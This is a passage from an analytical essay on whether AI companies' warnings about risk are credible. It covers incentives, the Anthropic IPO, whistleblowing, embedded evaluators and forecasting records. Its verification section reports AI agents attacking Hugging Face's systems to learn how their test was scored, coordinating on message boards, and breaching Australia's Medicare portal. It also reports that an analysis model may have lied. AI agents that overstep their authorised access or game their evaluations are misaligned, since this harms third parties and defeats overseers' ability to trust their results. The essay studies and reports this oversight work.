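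A second suspicion is that companies want rules that would shut out their rivals. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. A large company can afford lawyers and safety tests that would ruin a small one. Limits on the pace of development, like those Amodei proposes, would also tend to keep the leading companies ahead.

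The companies' responses to proposed rules fit this theory only partly. *TIME* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that would have spared small competitors because it covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. This record suggests that OpenAI, at least, saw regulation more as a cost than as an opportunity, although a company that wanted regulation as a barrier might still reject a bill that mainly burdened itself.

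AI companies can also profit from reassuring the public. People who think a product may kill them will ask their representatives to restrict it, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes political committees with Silicon Valley money that are trying to minimize restrictions. According to Gizmodo, the executives who spent years warning of disaster while selling their products are now "telling everyone to calm down". If a company can profit from alarm one year and from calm the next, knowing that it has an interest isn't enough to work out which of its statements to distrust.

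### From interest to disbelief

People who dismiss the warnings as hype seldom spell out their reasoning. It seems to go like this:

1. People at AI companies profit when the public believes that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous.
2. People who profit from a claim are more likely to make it when it is false.
3. So a warning from someone at an AI company is no evidence of danger.
4. So the danger is not real.

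Whether the companies profit from fear is uncertain, for the reasons Serazio and his opponents give, and it probably varies with the claim. Saying that their models are astonishingly capable is good for business, but admitting that they have no plan for controlling them, which is roughly what Hubinger said about superintelligence, might raise legal concerns for customers.

Profit encourages false claims, and the drug studies support this, but it does not by itself make such claims worthless as evidence. A warning would be worthless only if the speaker were just as likely to issue it without a real danger as with one. Sponsored drug studies are much more reliable than that, and anyone who thinks warnings about AI are worse needs to explain why.

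The final step is the weakest, because a motive may explain why someone is speaking but cannot show that what they say is false. Locksmiths profit from the fear of burglary, but burglary is still a real risk. If a locksmith's word is worthless, the householder should go back to what she believed about burglary before he spoke, and look for better evidence.

The listener in the earlier example shows how much a stake can weaken a warning. She started at 2%, and a warning from a researcher with no special stake took her to about 7.5%. Suppose instead that the researcher profits from alarm, and would still warn in 80% of the cases where the danger was real, but would also warn in 60% of the cases where it was not, up from 20%. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 80/60, or about 1.3. Her odds then move from 1:49 to 4:147, so the warning raises her probability only from 2% to about 2.6%.

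Next, suppose that the researcher would lose a job or a great deal of money by speaking out. Fewer people would then warn of real dangers, say 40%, but false alarms might fall further, to 5%. A warning would be 8 times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, and would raise the listener's probability of danger to 8/57, or about 14%.

| The researcher | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Her estimate after a warning | Her estimate if the researcher looks and stays silent |
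|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no special stake | 80% | 20% | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| Profits from alarm | 80% | 60% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Pays a price for warning | 40% | 5% | 14% | 1.3% |

None of these warnings lowers her estimate below 2%. A warning would do that only if the researcher were more likely to give it when there was no danger, which is unlikely even when the motive is marketing. Suspicion alone can therefore justify ignoring a warning, but not treating it as evidence of safety.

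When people lose a lot by speaking out, many who see a real danger will say nothing, so silence is weak evidence of safety. In the example, silence lowers her estimate only to 1.3%, as the last column shows.

A sacrifice makes a warning more convincing only if it deters false warnings more than true ones. The numbers in the table follow if half of the original false alarms were insincere and half were honest mistakes, and the sacrifice deters all the insincere speakers and half of the sincere ones, whether they are right or wrong. False alarms then fall from 20% to 5% and true warnings from 80% to 40%. But if every false alarm had been an honest mistake, false alarms would have fallen only to 10%. The ratio would have stayed at 4 and the listener's confidence in the warning at 7.5%, the same as without the sacrifice. A sacrifice is therefore much weaker evidence that people are right than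 that they believe what they say.

### What Coxon gave up

Coxon's resignation cost him shares in Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon told Axios he had been at the company for four months and that employees have to stay for six before they own any of their shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. If he had stayed until November, he would have owned shares just before they began trading on the stock market.

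Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, so he profits if frightening people about AI raises the value of AI companies, though he would presumably lose money if the temporary ban he has suggested took effect. He also became famous overnight, having been little known outside the field, and on the day of Anthropic's stock market debut he addressed more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters. There is no reason to think he resigned for the attention, but an account of his interests should include it along with his shares.

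He said in the interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he worried about what the pressure to race would do later. This is to his credit, because someone who wanted to cause as much alarm as possible would be unlikely to have volunteered it.

Hubinger risked less with his warning. He still works at Anthropic, as Stanciuc (2026) noted at the time in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, and his chief executive soon said much the same things. He could not have been sure of that reaction when he posted, but Anthropic's leaders had talked openly about catastrophe for years, which made it safer for an employee to do so.

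### The right to warn

Speaking out used to cost OpenAI employees much more. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that departing employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. The New York Times put the equity he was risking at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. After the story came out, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's vested equity, and he kept his. That makes little difference to what his refusal shows, because he did not know when he refused that he would keep the equity.

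On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism of the company over risks, to create an anonymous way to report concerns, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because these usually cover illegal acts, and many of the things that worried them were legal. All four signatories then working at OpenAI withheld their names.

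The letter's signatories said that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, which counts against the sales-pitch argument. The exit agreements are good evidence of those incentives. A company that regarded its employees' fears as free advertising would not have threatened to take their savings if they spoke. Serazio could reply that a company might like vague warnings about the power of AI and dislike specific complaints about its own conduct. The agreements would have suppressed mainly the specific complaints, which are also more useful to the public and easier to check.

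The non-disparagement agreements also made silence harder for outsiders to interpret. Before May 2024, people reassured that so few former OpenAI employees were complaining didn't know how many had signed one.

### What Anthropic told its investors

When Anthropic filed to sell shares on 26 October 2026, it had to list the risks to investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that some of its staff share this concern. The company also said that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

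*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words in the filing's risk section, against 15,600 in the one Meta filed when it went public. But the risk section from Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company whose products nobody expects to cause human extinction, ran to 50,400. American investors can sue a company for leaving a serious risk out of such a filing, and they have a much weaker case if the company disclosed it, so companies list almost every risk their lawyers can think of. A company gives up nothing by issuing a warning that protects it from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that the company is alarmed.

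The filing is more useful as a test of the sales-pitch theory, since it is a sales document. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, finds some support for the theory, writing that AI's enormous risk and potential are together, in some ways, Anthropic's "main selling point". The founders' letter to shareholders says the company exists largely to help the world avoid AI's dangers. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who takes extinction very seriously, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He complains that Anthropic mentions extinction only briefly, tries to sound as much like a normal company as possible, and plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

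If Mowshowitz is right, the people selling the shares thought that mentioning extinction would put buyers off. That is awkward for anyone who thinks AI companies warn of extinction to attract investors. It is also awkward for Anthropic, which called for the whole industry to slow down in September but sounded calmer to investors in October. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus for the public.

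Anthropic has also tried to build disinterestedness into the company. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose "financially disinterested trustees" can elect and remove a majority of the board. This is close to Merton's idea that institutions, more than personal virtue, keep people honest. However, the founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and by Mowshowitz's reading they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

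Some of Anthropic's old allies no longer trust it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company hired most of its early staff from among people who worked on AI safety, but that several prominent figures in that community broke with it before the share sale. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". These critics are certainly not trying to promote its shares, which closed their first day of trading at a price that valued the company at about $1.76 trillion. Adler does have a stake of his own, because he co-founded an organization that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies and would have less work if people didn't worry about them.

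### Six weeks, or two to three days

On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would also hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse were better.

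In December the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, estimated how long the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* gives a median estimate of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, as does all work at rival companies.

The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the delay was only a gesture. The forecast estimates how much safer the world becomes, while sincerity depends on what Anthropic gave up by delaying. A company could make a ruinous sacrifice that changed nothing because its competitors carried on. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone, so the company did somewhat more than he expected.

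The delay's cost to Anthropic is hard to estimate from outside. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic told investors its business would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wants to slow. If so, falling behind by even six weeks is a real risk. But the company went on selling its existing models, which had brought in $16.8 billion in the third quarter. *Fortune* reported that on 4 December the shares stood about 45% above the offering price, so investors do not seem to have been greatly alarmed. The delay is modest evidence that Amodei means what he says, and it would be stronger evidence if Anthropic kept to it while a competitor overtook the company.

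Anthropic has lost business more visibly over other dangers. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, after it refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The defence department then declared it a supply-chain risk, and the two sides are still in court. Nolan reports that the company warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends. The dispute shows that its leaders will give up business for some of their stated principles. It doesn't show how much they would give up to reduce the risk of extinction, which would require a much larger sacrifice.

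### A letter from people without ties to the industry

Another way to deal with conflicts of interest is to rely on people who have none. On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, about their "extreme concern" at the pace of AI development. They asked the society to declare an emergency, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). Near the start of their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, they wrote, "None of us have any significant involvement with AI companies."

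Ben Green, an Oxford mathematician, explains in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026) that people kept asking whether the warnings were just hype from AI companies. He thought that he and his colleagues could answer because they could see the speed of progress for themselves. According to Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, the letter describes models that went in three months from about the level of a strong student to solving several open research questions. Another 500 mathematicians later endorsed the letter, and on 29 October about 300 people filled the Royal Society's headquarters for a conference on mathematics in the age of AI, with 700 more online.

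The rule against industry ties made the signatories more credible on that point. A mathematician can tell whether a proof is new and difficult, which most journalists and investors cannot, and a signatory with no money in AI has no obvious reason to exaggerate the abilities of the model that produced it. Anyone who suspected the companies of inflating their models' abilities now had the word of 42 people who were well qualified to judge.

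The letter's eligibility rule also excluded Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians. Tao published Green's post on his own blog and noted that he supported the letter but couldn't sign it because he had worked with the AI industry. That work is presumably part of why his opinion is worth having. The same rule would bar nearly everyone who has studied a model before its release. Tao disclosed both his opinion and his conflict of interest, which is arguably more useful to readers willing to weigh the two than leaving his name off.

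The signatories' independence also did not cover everything in the letter. They had their own evidence about how fast AI was learning mathematics, but much less about extinction. Luckhurst writes that the letter followed warnings from AI executives of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade. To the extent that the mathematicians relied on those warnings, they were passing on the judgment of the people whose interests had caused the doubt. Gowers, who has no more expertise on the subject than most of them, says he joined the scientific advisory panel of an AI safety institute "not because I am an expert".

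The letter is easy to confuse with *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, had published five days earlier. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). It is about the conflict between the technology industry and mathematics as a discipline (Howlett, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, 2026), so it would be a mistake to count its signatures as support for warnings about extinction.

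### Careers, causes and their funders

Mathematicians have a stake in AI even if they have never taken a company's money, because it may soon do much of their work. Gowers says that Jacob Tsimerman had two reasons for leaving mathematical research: he feared extinction, and he saw little future for the kind of research he enjoyed. It would be unfair to say that the second reason caused the first, but somebody whose life's work is under threat might well find it easier to believe that everyone is under threat.

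Thompson knew that ambition and loyalty can distort judgment as badly as money does, but he thought rules should concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate. The Royal Society signatories also focused on money. The listener's likelihood ratio, however, depends on everything that might lead someone to raise a false alarm, including influences that no disclosure form covers.

People at AI safety organizations have a stake in continuing to warn about AI. A charity that exists to prevent extinction by AI would have to close, or find something else to do, if its staff decided that the risk was negligible. Staff also tend to know one another and to have changed careers over the issue, which makes it hard to announce that they have stopped worrying. The Inquirer reports that some of these groups have begun signing up content creators to spread warnings online. Viewers should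 treat these videos much like any other sponsored videos, even if the sponsor is sincere.

Some of the safety movement's largest donors have also invested in AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who helped set up the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose philanthropic organization is among the biggest funders of AI safety work, invested in the same round. Both had worried about AI risk for years before investing, and it is not obvious which way their investments would push the people they fund. The investments give both men a reason to want AI companies to succeed, but their grants support people who want to slow those companies down. A grantee might hesitate to criticize Anthropic, though this autumn's public quarrels suggest that plenty do not.

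Critics of the warnings have interests too. Some have built careers on exposing technology companies' exaggerations and would be embarrassed if the warnings proved true. Some run organizations that depend on donors. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded after Google forced her out, focuses on harms AI is already causing. It started in 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and others. Those foundations do not sell AI, but a group that raises money to fight present harms competes for attention with people who say the greatest harm is still to come.

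## Outside verification: can others check what the companies know?

The people who can see most of the evidence about AI tend to have the largest stake in how the public receives it. Hubinger can study Anthropic's models from the inside, but Anthropic pays him to do it. People with no stake often can't see the evidence at all. The mathematicians who wrote to the Royal Society, for example, had no such tie but could not look inside the companies.

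The obvious remedy is to have someone without a stake examine the evidence and report back. The public would still have to take the checker's word, but would no longer be relying on the company's honesty. This works only if the company can't choose what the checker sees or edit what the checker writes. Older industries have found both conditions hard to meet.

### Auditors, bank examiners and crash investigators

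Investors can't inspect a company's books, so the law requires a listed company to have an outside accountant audit them. The system's weakness is that the company pays the auditor. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, about half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid enormous debts. Enron collapsed the next year. Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and set up a board to inspect the auditors, but the audited company still pays the fee.

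*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests how much this dependence matters. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories later polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

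Government examiners work year-round in the offices of the largest American banks, which can neither choose them nor turn them away. But the examiners report to the regulator in confidence, so their work does little to help the public decide what to believe. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors that its depositors could not read.

Air-accident investigators come closest to solving both problems. In the United States, Congress funds the National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel companies to hand over evidence and publishes its findings. The board relies on the aircraft's maker for technical help, because the maker knows the aircraft best, but the maker's staff take no part in deciding the cause of the crash.

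### METR's staff at Anthropic

Outside checks on AI companies used to come late and on the companies' terms. Evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face because it arose much earlier in development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its results.

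On 15 October Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement, which Amodei had promised in September. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now have company equipment, a place to work, and access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it will let evaluators see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. It wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they examine.

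METR decides what to publish about its risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require METR to remove certain confidential information. Anthropic's other evaluators, which include the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it free use of their models.

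On 5 November METR published a check on how fast AI is improving, the trend at the centre of Amodei's September essay. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of a public index of abilities, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

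METR guesses that AI itself is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This broadly supports what Amodei told the public, and it comes from people who do not work for him. METR's claim is narrower than the one in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which says without qualification that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. A company can get much faster at producing models that do well on clearly defined tasks without getting equally faster at everything else.

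But readers can't retrace most of the reasoning. METR discloses at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on that material, so the public at least knows how much it is taking on trust.

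The British parliament can't see the missing evidence either. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked for the full report, and Anthropic declined on 4 December. Byrne asked again the same day, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), requesting the report in confidence by 11 December. A bank could not refuse its examiners in this way. Protecting trade secrets is a much weaker reason to withhold evidence from a committee that can read it privately than to withhold it from the public.

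The most hostile assessment of the arrangement centres on that difference. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent, and Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR itself acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

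The objection about power is correct. The objection about independence is harder to settle, but METR has published findings that Anthropic had no reason to welcome. METR agreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it also thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, which an evaluator that only wanted to please the company could have left out.

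### Four assessors at OpenAI

Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. The program the company announced on 16 November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Four organizations will each examine an agreed subject.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models might secretly work against their developers. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models.

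Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. METR again takes no payment. Goodfire is less like an auditor, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

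Apollo's conditions, as quoted by Mowshowitz, let OpenAI ask for the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

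The rule about conversations partly protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also lets the company control a valuable kind of evidence. Suppose several employees told Apollo privately that their managers were more frightened than they admitted. Coxon reported this sort of thing, and Apollo would probably find no document to prove it. OpenAI could decline to confirm it, and readers would learn only that Apollo had heard something it couldn't publish. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.

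### Who established what about Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face shows how much outsiders can find out with unusually good access. Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR published a 91-page one written with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that Hugging Face included code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's report was almost all text and left out the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents.

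Nobody needed to trust OpenAI to know that a break-in had occurred. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and, as The Decoder reported, had called in the FBI before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its data was safe. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day.

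| Claim | Who established it | How far others could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders carried out about 17,600 actions at Hugging Face over two and a half days | Hugging Face, from its own systems | METR saw the same attack from the agents' side |
| About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack | METR, from records that OpenAI supplied | Only people to whom OpenAI gives the records |
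| The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test scored them | METR, from the agents' written reasoning | Only people to whom OpenAI gives the records |
| OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved, and shut it down afterwards | OpenAI | METR could not run the model |
| Agents had been using similar message boards since May, and got further into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July | OpenAI | Outside the scope of METR's investigation |

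METR did more than confirm OpenAI's account. Early reports, including The Decoder's, had said that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers, but the records of their reasons were at OpenAI. After reading those records, METR concluded that the agents were much more interested in how the scoring worked than in stealing answers. This difference matters for understanding the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI could have left the simpler explanation uncorrected.

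METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also explains how the investigators tested whether they had the full record. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the transcript each came from. From this, they estimated that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign of redaction.

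The investigators could not read all of this in six days on the premises, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. OpenAI provided free credits for the model, and METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. Such credits cannot be used to pay salaries, but the investigation would not have been possible on that schedule without them.

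OpenAI set the dates under investigation and agreed with METR on seven questions about what the agents did and why. By agreement, the investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, though METR reported that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it said so.

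These limits are relevant to Ball's criticism of the report's language. He complains that METR described agents carrying out "workstreams" and "R&D projects" with "coordinators" and "recruiters", as if they were a company. He quotes the linguist Brigitte Nerlich, of Nottingham University, who objects that there is "no framing of the corporations themselves" as investigators bound by norms and ethics. The report could leave readers with a clear idea of the agents' goals but little sense of the people who had built the system, switched off the usual safeguards and failed to notice the attack for a week.

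Ball says that OpenAI commissioned the report, which might suggest that it paid METR, but METR says it took no payment. The words he dislikes also describe fairly accurately how the agents divided up their work. But he is right about the omission, which results more from the agreed questions than from the vocabulary. A crash investigator would routinely examine the airline's maintenance and management. Here OpenAI wrote the account of its own conduct, and METR did not see it before publication. In that account, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

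METR also acknowledged a pressure like the auditor's. A checker that refuses a company's money can still depend on the company for access. METR relies on good working relationships with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions.

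### The breach that Australia learned about in September

Hugging Face noticed its break-in, but other victims may not notice theirs, and then the public depends on the AI company to disclose it. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

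For those three months, Australians would have found no public sign that AI agents had got into government systems, and no outside expert could have told them without access to OpenAI's records. The number of known incidents is therefore a minimum. An embedded evaluator might find and publish some of the others, but only if they fall within the agreed scope and the company allows publication in time. By contrast, American airlines must report an accident to the safety board immediately, even if no one outside the airline has noticed it.

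### Which claims outsiders can verify

Verification works best for incident reports, because the event has already happened and has usually left records, which more than one party may hold. People who agree on what an agent did can still disagree about what its behaviour reveals, as Anthropic's two explanations of its own models' break-ins show.

Outsiders can partly check claims about trends. METR could measure how fast Anthropic's models had improved, with a wide margin of error, but could not determine whether they will keep improving at that rate. Claims about mechanisms vary more in whether outsiders can check them. An evaluator can test whether a certain kind of training makes a model more deceptive, but nobody can yet test how a superintelligence would behave.

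Reassuring claims are harder to verify than alarming ones. A single break-in shows that a model can break in, but Navaie (2026) points out in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that no finite set of tests can show that a general-purpose system will never fail badly. Researchers also rarely check one another's safety claims. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample was tiny and only one person coded it, but the statistical upper limit on the share of such papers citing any of these checks was still about 28%.

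An evaluator can check only some of the inputs to an estimate of the probability of extinction. METR might learn a good deal about Anthropic's models and security, but Anthropic's records contain no evidence of how governments would respond to an emergency in 2035. METR's judgment that the risk from the July models was low is a well-informed second opinion about those models, but it does not measure the danger from future ones.

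Hubinger's other claim, that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, is much easier to check. An evaluator with an employee's access could ask to see a plan. If Anthropic produced one and let other alignment researchers read it, they could look for faults in it.

Verification can also make a policy recommendation more practical without showing that it is right. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, because rivals will not hold back if they suspect one another of cheating. METR's staff could establish from Anthropic's records whether it held off training its next model until January, but not whether the delay was worthwhile.

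## Track record: have those who warn been right before?

Nobody can look up what AI will do by 2036 in the way METR's staff can search Anthropic's records for what the company did. But a listener can look up how a person's earlier forecasts turned out, and Goldman thought this track record might be the best evidence a novice has. Judging it takes some care, because people can pick out the failed or successful predictions that suit their opinion of the forecaster.

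### How to score a forecast

If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, she hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Judging her takes many forecasts. She is well calibrated if her probabilities match how often it rains, so that it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives it a 70% chance.

Calibration alone isn't enough. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone could say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated without ever helping anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, also rewards a forecaster for telling wet days from dry ones. In its simplest form it is the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

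$$\text{Brier score} = (f - o)^2$$

Here *f* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident mistake scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The person who says "30%" every morning averages 0.21 over the year. A colleague who says 80% on two days in seven and 10% on the other five, and is well calibrated at both, averages 0.11.

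### What Tetlock found

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going and what would happen next. This made him wonder what the word "expert" meant, according to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026). Tetlock spent about two decades collecting some 28,000 predictions from 284 specialists. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the specialists on average did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming recent trends would continue.

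Philip Tetlock found that experts' accuracy as forecasters depended more on how they thought than on their politics or degrees. He borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many small ones. The foxes forecast better. The experts whom journalists consulted most often tended to do worse, perhaps because hedgehogs are more entertaining to interview.

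From 2011 to 2015 a US intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament on world events, and Tetlock's team of volunteers won it. He called the best 2% of them superforecasters. They usually started with how often similar events had happened, then often made small revisions to their estimates as news came in. They also looked for reasons they might be wrong. Most of them stayed near the top in later years, so luck alone can't explain their results.

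The popular claim that superforecasters beat experts is less well supported. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* points out that the best-known comparison combined the two groups' forecasts by different methods, which favoured the superforecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an automated forecasting system, notes that forecasting skill doesn't always carry over from one subject to another. Superforecasters also earned their reputation mostly on questions about events less than a year or so away.

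### Predictions that came too early

AI researchers have a long history of overpromising. In 1958 Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, nearly thirty years late. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

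Simon was an optimist, but people who warned about AI made the same kind of mistake. In 1993, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that collects failed predictions, marks this as wrong because the thirty years ran out in 2023. That is a little harsh, since Vinge wrote in the same essay that he would be surprised if it happened after 2030. Given its purpose, the site also has no reason to list predictions that came true.

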